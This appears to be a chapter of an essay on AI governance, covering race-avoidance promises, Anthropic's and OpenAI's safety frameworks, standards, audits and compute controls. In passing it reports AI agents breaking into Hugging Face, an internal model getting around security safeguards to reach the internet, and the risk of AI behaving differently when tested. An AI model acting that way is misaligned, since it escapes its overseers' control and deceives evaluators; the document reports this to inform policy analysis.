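Anthropic now restricts particular abilities instead of whole models. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) describes two versions of the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards in cybersecurity and biology. Organisations that work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos. The aim is to give defenders a head start, a possibility Shevlane and Dafoe raised in 2020 when they suggested sharing some tools only with selected people. This approach depends on Anthropic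 choosing the right applicants and on those applicants protecting their accounts. It also gives a private company considerable say over who can defend themselves with the best tools.

On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI went back to withholding research itself. *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* announced that their unreleased models had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had told the US government first. They did not name the algorithms or publish their methods, and they saw no immediate threat to the public. Newer US standards, designed to resist quantum computers, are not affected, and both companies plan to switch to them in the first half of 2027.

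The case for secrecy is much stronger here than it was for GPT-2. A defence exists, but organisations all over the world have to install it, and until they finish, a published method would help attackers more than defenders. The delay may be short, though. Two companies found such weaknesses independently, so a third laboratory probably can too, and it now knows from the announcement that the search is worthwhile. Some announcement was hard to avoid, because people will not replace cryptography that they think is sound. The task is clear, unlike in 2019, when nobody could say quite what the public should do with the months that OpenAI's delay had given them. The delay will have been worthwhile if enough organisations switch before somebody else publishes or uses an attack.

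## Promises by developers not to race

A developer that keeps its models private can still race to build the next one. Some people worried about racing therefore wanted developers to promise in advance how they would behave once the race became close.

### How a promise can change a race

One kind of promise makes losing less costly. In the two-team race of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, a safety level of 0.4 is the most that a leader can afford with a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5. Suppose the leader now promises the follower a share *f* of the prize, and that whatever the leader gives up is worth as much to the follower. If the leader's safety level is *s*, overtaking is still worth about *s* − 0.2 to the follower, but staying behind is now worth *s*(0.5 + *f*). Overtaking pays if

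*s* − 0.2 > *s*(0.5 + *f*), which simplifies to *s* > 0.2/(0.5 − *f*).

With a share *f* of 0.3, the leader can choose complete safety and be certain of 70 percent of the prize, instead of having a 40 percent chance of all of it. Sharing therefore benefits the leader, but only if the follower believes the promise, because a follower that doubts it will act as if *f* were zero.

A company can also promise to be careful if its rival is. In the version of Askell and colleagues' game where companies share their safety research, a company does better by being careful if the other is more likely than not to be careful too. A promise that raises a company's estimate of that chance from 40 to 60 percent therefore leads it to choose caution. But a careless company can make the same promise, so rivals should believe it only if breaking it would harm the company that made it or be easy to notice.

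Timing matters for both kinds. Suppose two companies with equal chances of winning agree that the winner will give the loser 30 percent of the prize. On average, each expects to give 15 percent and receive 15 percent, so neither expects to lose by signing. Once one company has a 90 percent chance of winning, it expects to give 27 percent and receive 3 percent. It would no longer sign, and if it has already signed, it has a reason to look for a way out of the agreement.

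### The Asilomar principle

Participants at the Future of Life Institute's 2017 conference at Asilomar drew up 23 principles for AI, each of which at least 90 percent of them supported. The race avoidance principle, which Conn discussed in *Can AI Remain Safe as Companies Race to Develop It?* (2017), reads: "Teams developing AI systems should actively cooperate to avoid corner-cutting on safety standards."

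A team that loses the race gets nothing under the principle, so the principle can work only by signaling that other teams will be careful too. The signal is weak because the principle doesn't specify the safety standards or what counts as cutting a corner. Each team judges its own conduct, and nobody can enforce the principle. Demis Hassabis of DeepMind and Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI signed it, and their companies continued to compete.

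Keeping the promise could become expensive if cooperating meant waiting for a slower rival to finish its tests, and it could also be illegal. Competition law seldom stops companies from publishing safety research, but it generally forbids rivals from agreeing to delay their products, because that restricts supply. A good safety reason might help their defence, but they could not count on it.

A 2023 resolution in the California Legislature, *California ACR 96 Asilomar AI Principles 2023*, repeated the principle word for word. The resolution does not bind developers, and its wording would be hard to enforce even if it did.

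### OpenAI's promise to stop and assist

In its Charter, published in April 2018, OpenAI promised to stop competing with, and start assisting, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI before OpenAI did. The Charter defined AGI by the ability to outperform people at most economically valuable work. The details would depend on the case, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

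OpenAI's promise to stop competing with a careful project that is ahead, and to help it instead, is mainly a promise to respond to caution with caution. A careful leader that believes the promise has one less competitor to fear, and a project that wants OpenAI's help has a reason to become more careful. The promise may also make losing easier for OpenAI's researchers to accept, since they would get to work on the winning project, but it offers OpenAI's investors nothing.

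OpenAI would decide for itself whether a rival was close enough to success and careful enough. Most developers probably think they are more careful than their competitors, and former OpenAI employees founded one of OpenAI's competitors, Anthropic. OpenAI would also need to know how a rival's unreleased research was going. To prove that it was close to success, the rival would have to show its best work to OpenAI, the company most able to copy it.

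The OpenAI Charter's suggested trigger for helping a rival, a better-than-even chance of success within two years, is a compromise between certainty and time. A rival with a 55 percent chance of success in two years has a 45 percent chance of needing longer, so OpenAI might give up its own project for one that stalls. Waiting for more certainty, however, would leave the rival less time to be careful. The Charter also assumes one clear leader. If OpenAI and two careful rivals each had a 60 percent chance, the Charter has no rule for deciding which of them should stop.

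No specific beneficiary can hold OpenAI to the clause, because OpenAI wrote that its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity", and humanity as a whole cannot sue. The attorneys general who supervise charities could in principle have objected to a breach, but they would have had trouble proving that a rival was "value-aligned". Competition law is another obstacle. A company can usually leave a market on its own, but a deal for one leading developer to stop competing with another and help it looks like a merger or an agreement not to compete, and regulators could block either.

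OpenAI gave up little by making the promise in 2018, when it was a non-profit with no product to sell. By 2026, its chief executive was describing the company as "buying huge amounts of compute while our revenue is relatively small". If it stopped competing, it would still have to pay for much of that computing power.

In 2023 OpenAI still cited the clause as one way its structure gave it good incentives. In October 2025 it restructured its business as a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* (Gioino, 2026) reports that OpenAI also removed the word "safely" from its mission statement.

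In April 2026, Altman (2026) set out five new principles in *Our principles* without repeating the promise, and Euronews (2026) concluded that OpenAI would no longer step aside. The Charter, including the clause, was still on OpenAI's website that June, but OpenAI (2026) named the new principles as the guide to its work in its public policy agenda that month, so the clause seems to be dormant.

Altman included a looser replacement. He expects periods when OpenAI will have to work with governments, international agencies and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further. This suits a race with several leaders better than the old clause does, but it does not specify what would trigger such cooperation. Altman also promised to be transparent about when and why OpenAI's principles change, but he did not explain what had happened to the old clause.

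### The Windfall Clause

In a 2019 talk, O'Keefe described a proposal to put Bostrom's common good principle into practice. The full version, *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020), proposed that AI companies sign a contract to give away part of their profits if those profits ever exceeded what any company had earned before. It defined a windfall as annual profits of at least 1 percent of world output.

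The amount owed would depend on profits as a share of world output. O'Keefe and colleagues gave this schedule as an illustration, not a firm proposal:

| Part of annual profits, as a share of world output | Portion of that part owed |
|---|---|
| First 0.1% | 0% |
| From 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| From 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

The donation schedule works like income tax brackets. A company with profits of 2 percent of world output owes nothing on the first 0.1 percent, 1 percent of the next 0.9 percent, and 20 percent of the last 1 percent. The total is 0.009 + 0.2 = 0.209 percent of world output, or about 10 percent of the company's profits. If world output were $100 trillion, the company would earn $2 trillion and give away $209 billion. At profits of 10 percent of world output, its donation would rise to about 18 percent of profits.

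For comparison, Apple, then the most profitable technology company, earned about 0.06 percent of world output in 2018. O'Keefe and colleagues found only one existing company in the second bracket, the Saudi state oil company Aramco, and no company in history that would have reached the third.

O'Keefe and colleagues designed the clause mainly to compensate people who lose their jobs and to limit inequality. It could also slow a race by reducing what others lose when one company wins, but this effect is probably small. In the two-team example above, the leader had to promise 30 percent of the prize to its rival. A company with profits of 2 percent of world output would pay about 10 percent of those profits, spread across the world, and the owners of a losing company would hardly notice their share. Foreign governments might care more, because their citizens would benefit, and O'Keefe and colleagues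 suggested that host governments would therefore be less likely to seize a signatory's business. But money would not reassure a government that mainly feared losing military power.

This promise has a much clearer trigger than OpenAI's, because an outsider can compare a company's accounts with an estimate of world output from a body such as the World Bank. O'Keefe and colleagues wanted total payments to rise smoothly, so that a company would never gain by earning less, and they wanted consolidated accounts, so that it could not hide profits in a subsidiary. But a company that spends its revenue on research and computing power may report little profit and owe nothing, even if it is spending the money to win a race.

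The clause would also be easier to enforce, because each company would sign a contract with an organisation set up to distribute the money, and that organisation could sue. The small payments in the second bracket are partly meant to help it win, since a company that has already been paying cannot easily claim that it never meant to be bound. It is less certain that a court could make a company that earned 2 percent of world output pay $209 billion, since such a company could afford a very long lawsuit and might persuade a government to change the law.

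Company directors have to act in their company's interest, and O'Keefe and colleagues argued that American directors could lawfully sign the promise because its expected cost was low. If the chance of owing $209 billion is one in a thousand, the expected cost is $209 million. In return, a company might gain goodwill with customers, governments and staff. They cited a study in which companies with a strong reputation for social responsibility paid wages 38 percent lower than companies with a poor one. But the legal argument weakens as a windfall becomes more likely. If the chance rises to one in two, the expected cost exceeds $100 billion, and signing becomes much harder to defend.

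Competition law should be a smaller problem here than for the other promises, because each company contracts with a charity rather than a rival. Competition from companies that have not signed is a bigger worry, because they can reinvest the money that a signatory gives away. This is one reason the schedule requires so little until profits are huge.

No leading developer is known to have signed a Windfall Clause. The closest equivalent was a limit that OpenAI put on its investors' returns in 2019, with anything above it going to the non-profit. In 2023, OpenAI described the limit as a way to avoid an incentive to deploy something catastrophically dangerous. Its 2025 restructuring removed the limit and gave the non-profit about 26 percent of the company. In a windfall, this stake could be worth more to the public than the Windfall Clause would have been, if the company does not dilute it too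 much by selling new shares. But it does less to weaken the incentive to win, because investors' returns are now unlimited.

### Promises that depend on what rivals do

Developers' later promises about racing are in their safety frameworks, which describe the dangerous abilities they look for and how they will respond. Anthropic first published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. According to Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the policy set out the safeguards required at each level of capability and committed the company to pause development if those safeguards were not ready. The policy had always allowed for revision if other developers did not make similar commitments, but many people outside the company understood the pause as a firm promise, and some employees had described it that way.

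Anthropic dropped this commitment in February 2026. The version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July attributes the change to a collective action problem. If one developer pauses while others continue with weak safeguards, the least careful developers set the pace and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research. Anthropic did not think this had happened yet, but considered it likely enough to prepare for. An executive said, in a remark that Semafor repeated, that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

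The policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. It also contains three commitments that depend on competitors:

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has a "highly capable" model, or soon will, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | To require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and to delay as needed while it has a significant lead |
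| There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong safety argument | To match or exceed those competitors' overall reduction of risk, and to delay until it can |
| A competitor has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, though not necessarily to delay |

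A model is "highly capable" if it could replace all of Anthropic's researchers at a competitive cost, or if AI is dramatically speeding up AI progress.

The table does not cover a close race in which at least one competitor is careless, the case that theorists of racing worried about most. Anthropic does not promise to delay in that case, though it says it would strongly consider pausing in situations outside the table. If it goes ahead largely because rivals are already creating the same risk, its board and an independent trust must approve the decision, and it must explain publicly how the comparison with rivals affected its reasoning.

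In the second commitment in the table, Anthropic promises to be cautious if it judges that there is strong evidence other developers are too. If every developer made this promise and waited for such evidence about the rest, none would have to be cautious first. Somebody has to produce the evidence, and Anthropic says it intends to invest in demonstrating its own safety measures. Developers would also need a way to check each other's claims, preferably through outsiders, because competition law can limit how much sensitive information competitors share directly.

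OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already allowed for the possibility that rivals would have weaker safeguards. OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework lets the company lower its safeguards if another developer releases a dangerous system without comparable ones. OpenAI must first confirm rigorously that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to announce the change and to remain more protective than the other developer. Google DeepMind's February 2025 Frontier Safety Framework is less specific. It presents the safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry, and the company's own adoption of them may depend on whether others adopt similar ones.

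These exceptions make more sense for some dangers than for others. If criminals can already get help with a weapon from a careless company's model, a second model with weak safeguards may add little risk. But if the danger is that a system escapes its developers' control, each new system adds another chance of disaster, as in Dewey's model of successive AI projects, and the fact that a competitor is already taking the risk does little to justify taking it too.

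In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz thought Anthropic was basically giving up on hard commitments, but he preferred an open retreat to a silent one. He has a point, since the policy had never bound Anthropic tightly if the company could revise it when it became burdensome. Still, when a developer drops a well-known promise just as it is about to matter, companies have less reason to believe the next one, even if it is sincere.

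### Slowing down without having promised to

In November 2026 Anthropic took some of the steps that it had once promised to take but no longer did. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that the company had delayed the first stage of training its next models by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve their alignment and protect them from theft. It also paused general releases of new frontier models until it could better detect misuse. After training any model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using that model to research improvements to later ones.

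Anthropic had said earlier that month that it met its own threshold for AI dramatically accelerating research, which is also its test for a "highly capable" model. The first commitment in the table probably did not apply, though. Anthropic's chief executive said that American developers are "rarely more than a few months apart", so a company would struggle to show that no competitor would soon have such a model. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) presented the steps as voluntary and still called a complete pause infeasible and undesirable.

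OpenAI had also slowed down, but after security incidents. Axios reported that it paused training after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, described a second delay in September, after an internal model got around security safeguards and reached the internet without permission. Anthropic said no such incident had prompted its own delay.

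These delays are evidence against the strongest claim about racing, that no company can slow down alone. Berkowitz reported that David Sacks, a former Trump official, had challenged Anthropic and OpenAI in September to slow down without waiting for the government. According to the report, Sacks said a refusal would show that their proposals were a bid for favourable regulation. Both companies have now accepted some delay. But six weeks is shorter than the usual gap between competitors, so these delays don't show that either company would accept one long enough to put it well behind.

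Amodei argues that a company's example can still change what its rivals do. Many recruits join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, and he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He writes that those companies almost always become more interested in the practice afterward. O'Keefe and colleagues hoped the same recruiting benefit would attract companies to the Windfall Clause. Amodei's argument is plausible for practices that rivals can copy easily, but less so for giving up first place.

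Chinese companies don't have to follow an American competitor's example. Amodei had acknowledged in September that if Chinese projects do not slow down too, democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over China. Lifland (2026) considers that lead far too short in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*. He and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project think that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, so they want an immediate pause in AI research and development, followed by negotiations with China.

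## Standards, audits and verification

Anthropic promised in 2026 to match its competitors' caution, but only if there is strong evidence of that caution. Governance researchers had been looking for ways to provide and check such evidence since at least 2018, because a promise supports cooperation only if others can see whether it is kept.

The two-company game of Askell and colleagues gives a rough idea of how good the checking has to be. In the prisoner's dilemma version, a careful company earns 3 if its rival is careful and 0 if not, while one that cuts corners earns 4 and 1. Now suppose a regulator fines companies that cut corners an amount *F*, but catches them only with probability *q*. If a company thinks its rival will be careful with probability *p*, being careful pays when

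3*p* > 4*p* + (1 − *p*) − *qF*, which simplifies to *qF* > 1.

The result does not depend on *p*, so good enough inspection can replace trust. With a fine of 2, inspectors have to catch more than half of the cheats. If they catch one in ten, the fine has to exceed 10, but a company can't pay more than it owns.

### When states cooperate

In his 2018 agenda, Dafoe offered six conjectures about when states are more likely to cooperate on advanced AI, and compared AI with other subjects of international agreement:

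| Cooperation is more likely if | How AI compares |
|---|---|
| Both sides see a strong interest in an agreement | Possibly better, if they come to see racing as an existential risk |
| They already trust each other | Possibly better, since China and the West got on fairly well for rivals in an arms race |
| They agree on what compliance means | Worse |
| Anyone can check compliance easily, quickly and in public | Worse, though technology might help |
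| A side loses little if the other cheats | Worse, though technology might help |
| There is otherwise little to gain by cheating | Worse |

The trust was already wearing thin, because the United States had started a trade war with China the month before Dafoe published this version.

How quickly inspectors need to detect a violation depends on the "breakout time", which is how long the violator needs to gain a real advantage from it. Inspections twice a year can protect an agreement if the breakout time is two years, but not if it is two months. Dafoe thought technical research might make violations easier to detect or less damaging, and wanted it to start immediately.

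He also described four kinds of international body, each stronger than the last:

1. A safety agency writes standards, so that everyone knows what counts as compliance.
2. An inspectorate, like the International Atomic Energy Agency or the World Trade Organization (WTO), also rules on violations and authorises states to impose sanctions.
3. An enforcer has enough power to punish violators itself.
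4. An "Atomic Development Authority", named after a body in the failed American plan of 1946, controls the dangerous technology. For AI, it would run a global project with a monopoly on militarily important systems, outside the control of the great powers.

Dafoe considered the safety agency almost certainly feasible and worth pursuing. He was much less sure whether great powers would give up enough authority to the stronger bodies, or how anyone would keep such a body from becoming tyrannical. A safety agency would not by itself make cheating less attractive, but the other three would all need its standards so that inspectors knew what to look for.

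### How a voluntary standard spreads

Cihon (2019), in *Standards for AI Governance*, argued that the world did not have to wait for a new agency, because existing organisations already wrote technical standards that companies followed in most countries. The main organisations for AI were IEEE, an engineers' association, and a joint committee of two international bodies, ISO and IEC.

Companies willingly follow some standards, such as those that let phones call each other, because they make products more useful. A pollution standard helps other people at the company's expense, so somebody has to enforce it, often by paying an auditor to inspect the company and issue a certificate. Many safety standards for AI would need enforcement too.

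Standards are nominally voluntary, but Cihon described several ways they become hard to avoid. If ISO published a standard for designing AI systems that fail safely, the US Department of Defense, which already uses international standards in its software contracts, could require suppliers to follow it. A large supplier would then apply it everywhere, because running two processes costs more than running one, and would demand the same of its contractors. It might also lobby other governments to require the standard, so that its competitors bear the same burden. DuPont similarly lobbied for a global ban on chemicals that damage the ozone layer after the United States had regulated them. WTO members that regulate a product also have to use the international standard if a suitable one exists, so a country with different rules may face a trade complaint.

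Companies sometimes pay a lot to comply with standards. Certification under ISO 14001, a standard for environmental management, can cost more than $100,000 per facility, yet by 2017 there were more than 360,000 certificates in 171 countries. Cihon acknowledged that this had not solved the larger environmental problems. One reason is that a certificate shows only that a company has a system for managing its pollution, which is easier to check than whether its pollution is low.

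Cihon hoped that standards could spread methods for making AI systems robust, explainable and safe when they fail. He also wanted standards for how laboratories conduct research. A laboratory that follows a known procedure shows its rivals something about how careful it is without revealing its discoveries, which would avoid some of the dangers Bostrom saw in openness.

However, the usual pressures to adopt standards are weakest in research. The WTO rule covers products and the processes for making them, but not basic research, and customers cannot insist on a certificate for a system that the developer never sells. Cihon concluded that AI researchers were unlikely to get a safety standard for basic research without a concerted effort of their own. Google and Microsoft were then the only leading AI organisations on the American committee that fed into ISO's work on AI.

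O'Keefe, Leung and Anderljung (2022), in *How technical safety standards could promote TAI safety*, renewed the case for standards on "transformative AI" (TAI), meaning AI that would change the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. They saw standard safety procedures as a way to spread good practice and prepare for regulation, and wanted people who understood AI safety to help write them. Cihon agreed, but added that standards seldom influence the most advanced companies and usually spread the best companies' existing practices to the rest.

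That is a serious limitation if the first developer to build a dangerous system determines the outcome. It matters less if several developers are close together, because then the least careful one may be the main danger, and raising the minimum helps. Another commenter feared that responsible developers would follow the standards and lose the race to one that ignored them. This could happen if the standards were purely voluntary, which is a good reason to make the important ones compulsory.

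### Claims that outsiders can check

By 2020 more than 80 AI organisations had published ethical principles, but outsiders had little way to tell whether the organisations followed them. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2020) proposed that developers instead make verifiable claims, which it defined as falsifiable statements that evidence and arguments can make more or less likely to be true. "Outside testers had the final model for two months before release" fits this definition better than "We take safety seriously".

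Brundage and colleagues recommended ten mechanisms in three groups:

| Group | Mechanisms |
|---|---|
| Institutions | Outside audits; "red teams" that attack a system to find its flaws; rewards for people who report flaws; sharing reports of incidents |
| Software | Audit trails; interpretability; machine learning that protects private data |
| Hardware | Secure chips; precise measurement of computing power; computing power for academics |

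A developer may have good reasons to keep its code, its customers' data or a dangerous capability secret, but it can also use those reasons as an excuse to avoid scrutiny. An outside auditor can examine the secret material in private and publish only a conclusion, such as whether the testers really had the final model for two months.

The auditor could be a government agency with the power to punish, a private firm, or the developer's own staff, and someone has to pay for the audit. Brundage and colleagues pointed out that accounting firms have a reputation to protect, although that did not stop Arthur Andersen from approving Enron's misleading accounts. They also discussed a "regulatory market", in which a government sets the level of safety it wants and private regulators compete to achieve it. The government would have to check the results closely, or developers would choose the most lenient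 regulator. Their report recommended only a task force to work out how to conduct and fund audits.

An audit trail is a record of how people built and used a system. A good one for the car in the Uber crash would include the decision to switch off the emergency brake, who approved it and what tests came before it. Brundage and colleagues wanted standards bodies to decide what such records should contain for safety-critical systems, since a company that chooses for itself may leave out details that make it look bad. Even a complete record may not explain why a neural network made a mistake, which is one reason they also recommended research on interpretability.

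Measuring computing power sounds simpler. As an invented example, suppose a company promises to get outside tests for any model whose training takes more than 10<sup>25</sup> calculations. It trains a model for 30 days on 10,000 chips, each capable of 10<sup>15</sup> calculations a second. If the chips work at 45 percent of their capacity, the total is about 1.2 × 10<sup>25</sup>, and the company owes the tests. At 35 percent it is 0.9 × 10<sup>25</sup>, and the company does not. An outsider who knows only the number of chips and days cannot tell which is right. Brundage and colleagues therefore asked at least one laboratory to measure a single project in great detail and report whether others could do the same. (Later proposals would have the chips themselves do some of the checking.)

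They also cautioned that some important claims cannot be verified at all, and that being able to check a claim does not give a developer a reason to behave well. The mechanisms work only if a regulator, customer or rival acts on the results.

### Technical AI governance

Research on such tools grew into a field that people were calling technical AI governance by the early 2020s. It covers technical work that mainly helps norms, laws and agreements function, such as enforcing rules through hardware or software, protecting models from theft, forecasting progress and drafting standards. A researcher in this field might try to help outsiders check whether a system is safe, rather than try to make it safe as an alignment researcher would. Interpretability belongs to both fields. Technical AI governance also includes some of the work Critch had in mind when he asked technical researchers to prepare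 for governance demands.

Work on inspection tools gave engineers a way to contribute to governance without becoming lobbyists or political scientists. It also made two of Dafoe's six conditions more likely to be met, the two he thought technology might help with. But an inspection tool is only as useful as the standard it checks against, and the standards are the weakest part of this approach.

### No agreed measure of safety

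Standards for steel or brakes rest on tests that engineers trust, but advanced AI has few such tests. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) noted wide agreement that standards matter for the safety of the most advanced AI, but frequent confusion about what the word means. *Safety Cases* (2024) similarly noted that researchers had called on developers to show that their systems were safe but had not specified what evidence would show it.

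Regulators can set rules for what a developer does rather than for how safe its system is. *Safety standards*, an essay on AI regulation, gives the example of a rule for systems that can replicate autonomously. The developer would have to spend at least 5 percent of the training costs on security audits over a month before deploying the system. An accountant could check the spending, but a company can spend the money and still have poor security. ISO 14001, the environmental management standard, has much the same weakness, because a company can meet it and still have a poor environmental record.

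Even a precise test can mislead if the product being tested can detect it. Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose software recognised an official emissions test and cut pollution only while it lasted. Regulators had a clear limit and a reliable instrument, but they got the wrong results for years, until outside researchers measured the cars on the road. A commenter on the 2022 essay about standards asked what the equivalent scandal would look like for transformative AI. It could be worse, because an AI system might learn to behave differently during tests without anyone programming it to. Checking systems in ordinary use would help, as it did with the cars, though some failures would come too late to learn from.

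### Europe's late standards

The European Union has relied on standards more heavily than strategists could have expected in 2019. Its AI Act, published in July 2024, sets requirements for "high-risk" systems, such as those employers use to screen job applicants, and for general-purpose models such as OpenAI's GPTs. The Future of Life Institute's *Standard Setting* (2022) explains that "harmonised" standards turn requirements that can be vague into concrete technical ones. A company that follows these standards gets a "presumption of conformity", meaning that regulators assume it meets the corresponding requirements unless evidence shows otherwise.

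Standards for high-risk AI systems have been slow to arrive in the EU. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act*, a timeline updated in October 2026, the European Commission asked two standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write them in May 2023. The bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The first harmonised standard, on quality management for AI providers, appeared in October 2026, and the rest are still in development.

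In the Digital Omnibus on AI, a 2026 amendment, lawmakers postponed the rules for high-risk systems, giving the missing standards as one reason. The rules will apply from December 2, 2027, to the uses listed in the Act, and from August 2, 2028, to AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, called the changes more cosmetic than real and complained that the EU had only given itself more time. She thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and wanted the amendment to cut the requirements.

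The delay shows a weakness in Cihon's plan. If a law depends on a standard, a slow committee can delay the law, and a company that dislikes the law has a reason not to hurry the committee. The delay could have happened without anyone stalling on purpose, since committees work by consensus and AI changes faster than they usually work.

General-purpose models are closer to what people worried about catastrophic risk had in mind. The duties for these models already apply, but by October 2026 the Commission had not even requested standards for them. It points developers instead to a voluntary code of practice, which it presents as a practical tool comparable to harmonised standards. But following the code does not bring a presumption of conformity, so it gives developers less legal protection than following a harmonised standard would. Meta refused to sign the code when it came out in 2025. The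 code is still probably the better instrument for now, because it could be finished in time for the duties it supports.

Whoever writes a harmonised standard decides much of what the law requires in practice. *Harmonising AI* (2021) was early to point out the economic interests involved, and found that academics had hardly discussed them. Cihon wrote that influencing a standards body takes technical expertise, money, timely information and knowledge of how the institution works. Large companies have all four. In *More Skeptical About Standards (and value-aligned design and AI non-exceptionalism)* (2023), Bryson worried that large companies use standards too much for regulatory capture, the problem Filan had raised about rules in general. But excluding companies would not work, because they know the most about the systems.

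Governments also compete for influence over standards. Brookings (2024) reported that the United States, China and the EU treat standards as critical to their AI strategies, and that their involvement can damage the research-driven process that makes standards useful. Cihon had expected something like this after watching the fight over 5G mobile networks, in which companies stood to earn large sums if a standard used their patents.

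More openness would make it easier to see who is shaping the rules. Many standards cost hundreds of dollars to read, even when a law relies on them. In November 2026, Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho discussed the bodies writing the AI Act's standards (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012* (Adach, 2026), written on behalf of the technology group OpenForum Europe, welcomes the Commission's proposal for a new law on European standardisation.

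## Computing power as the favoured lever

In the early 2020s many governance researchers came to prefer compute to data, talent and ideas as a way to influence AI development. Compute means the computing power used to train and run AI systems, and the chips and data centres that supply it. Much of its appeal is that a customs officer can count chips or stop a shipment without deciding what a well-made AI system looks like, whereas Europe's standards bodies have to decide that before anyone can check for one.

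### How hardware became a policy question

In the mid-2010s, reports on AI and society mentioned hardware mainly as one reason that machine learning had started to work. In *Computational Power and the Social Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), Tim Hwang argued that governments could also control it. Several groups were then writing ethical principles for AI researchers, and Hwang expected these to become harder to enforce as more people learned to use the technology. He described hardware as "more centralized, more able to be monitored" than software or data, and governments already had export controls and trade policy to work with.

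Hwang also noticed that compute was beginning to replace data. A program that practises in a simulation, or plays against itself, needs more computation and fewer examples from the real world. However, he warned that compute might not remain so important. Researchers were looking for ways to learn from a handful of examples, or to reuse in one field what a system had learned in another, and success could reduce the need for chips. Using chips as a lever would give anyone worried about losing access to them an extra reason to fund that research, which could make the lever less effective.

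Two months later, OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) reported that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, growing more than 300,000-fold. Doubling every two years, the traditional rate for chips, would have produced only a sevenfold increase. The paper also noted that compute is "unusually quantifiable", whereas progress in algorithms and data is hard to track.

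*Interpreting AI compute trends* (Carey, 2018) soon examined what would happen if experiments kept growing so fast. By a rough calculation, doubling every 3.4 months multiplies compute by about 11.5 a year. Even if the price of compute halves every two years, spending has to grow about eightfold a year, and a $1 million training run becomes a $36 billion one after five years. Growth was slower over a longer period, with compute doubling about every six months between 2010 and 2023, but this was still far faster than chips improved, and developers made up the difference by buying more chips.

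In 2020 and 2021 Saif Khan and his colleagues at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, traced the supply chain for these chips from design software to finished product. The most advanced factories were in Taiwan and South Korea, and they depended on machines from a few companies in the Netherlands, Japan and the United States. A small group of friendly governments could therefore decide who got advanced chips, at least for a while.

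Lennart Heim, an electrical engineer, combined these ideas in his 2021 series *Transformative AI and Compute*, written for people worried about catastrophic risk. He thought compute was easier to govern than talent, ideas or data because it takes up space, uses a lot of energy and water, and has a concentrated supply chain. A few cloud companies also own much of it and rent it out.

Heim also found more agreement about the goal than in other parts of AI governance, where strategists disagreed about which goals to pursue. The people he spoke to wanted to keep compute away from less cautious developers, though they did not agree on specific policies. His evidence was informal, and he wrote a year before the survey of intermediate goals covered such questions more systematically. The agreement was also limited, because it left open who would decide which developers were less cautious. In a footnote,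 Heim judged it somewhat likely that governments would restrict exports of AI hardware more harshly within the next decades, and they did so about a year later.

### Four useful properties

The fullest statement of the case came from Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. They identified four properties that make compute governable and rated the other ingredients of AI, and the finished model, on the same scale:

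| | Compute | Data | Algorithms | Talent | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detectable | High | Low | Low | Medium | Low |
| Excludable | High | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Quantifiable | High | Medium | Medium | Low | Low |
| Concentrated supply | High | Low | Medium | Medium | High |

Compute is detectable because a large training run needs thousands of chips in one place. A cluster of 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips draws more than 25 megawatts excluding cooling, roughly what 20,000 American homes use. A data centre that size needs permits and a big grid connection. But most large data centres have nothing to do with AI, and an inspector who finds one still does not know what its computers are doing.

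Computing power is excludable because whoever holds a chip can stop others from using it. But nobody can take back an algorithm once it is published. In the 1970s, the US government tried and failed to restrict access to RSA, an encryption method.

People can also count chips and measure their speed, while nobody has a good unit for talent. Governments have good reasons not to control talent tightly anyway, because doing so means restricting where people work and what they study.

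A few companies dominate the supply chain for advanced AI chips. Nvidia had more than 90 percent of the market for designing data-centre AI chips in 2024. TSMC, in Taiwan, makes the large majority of the most advanced AI chips and relies on machines that only the Dutch company ASML produces. Those machines took decades and billions of dollars to develop, so a country that loses access to them cannot quickly build its own.

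These ratings are judgements, and Sastry and colleagues admitted that their focus on deep learning, which uses especially large amounts of compute, biased them toward thinking compute important. Their argument also depends on scale, because someone with a copy of a finished model can run it on a few dozen chips or fewer, which is very hard to detect. They wanted governments to regulate the development of the most powerful models as well as their use, because controlling chips is much less effective once a dangerous model has been copied.

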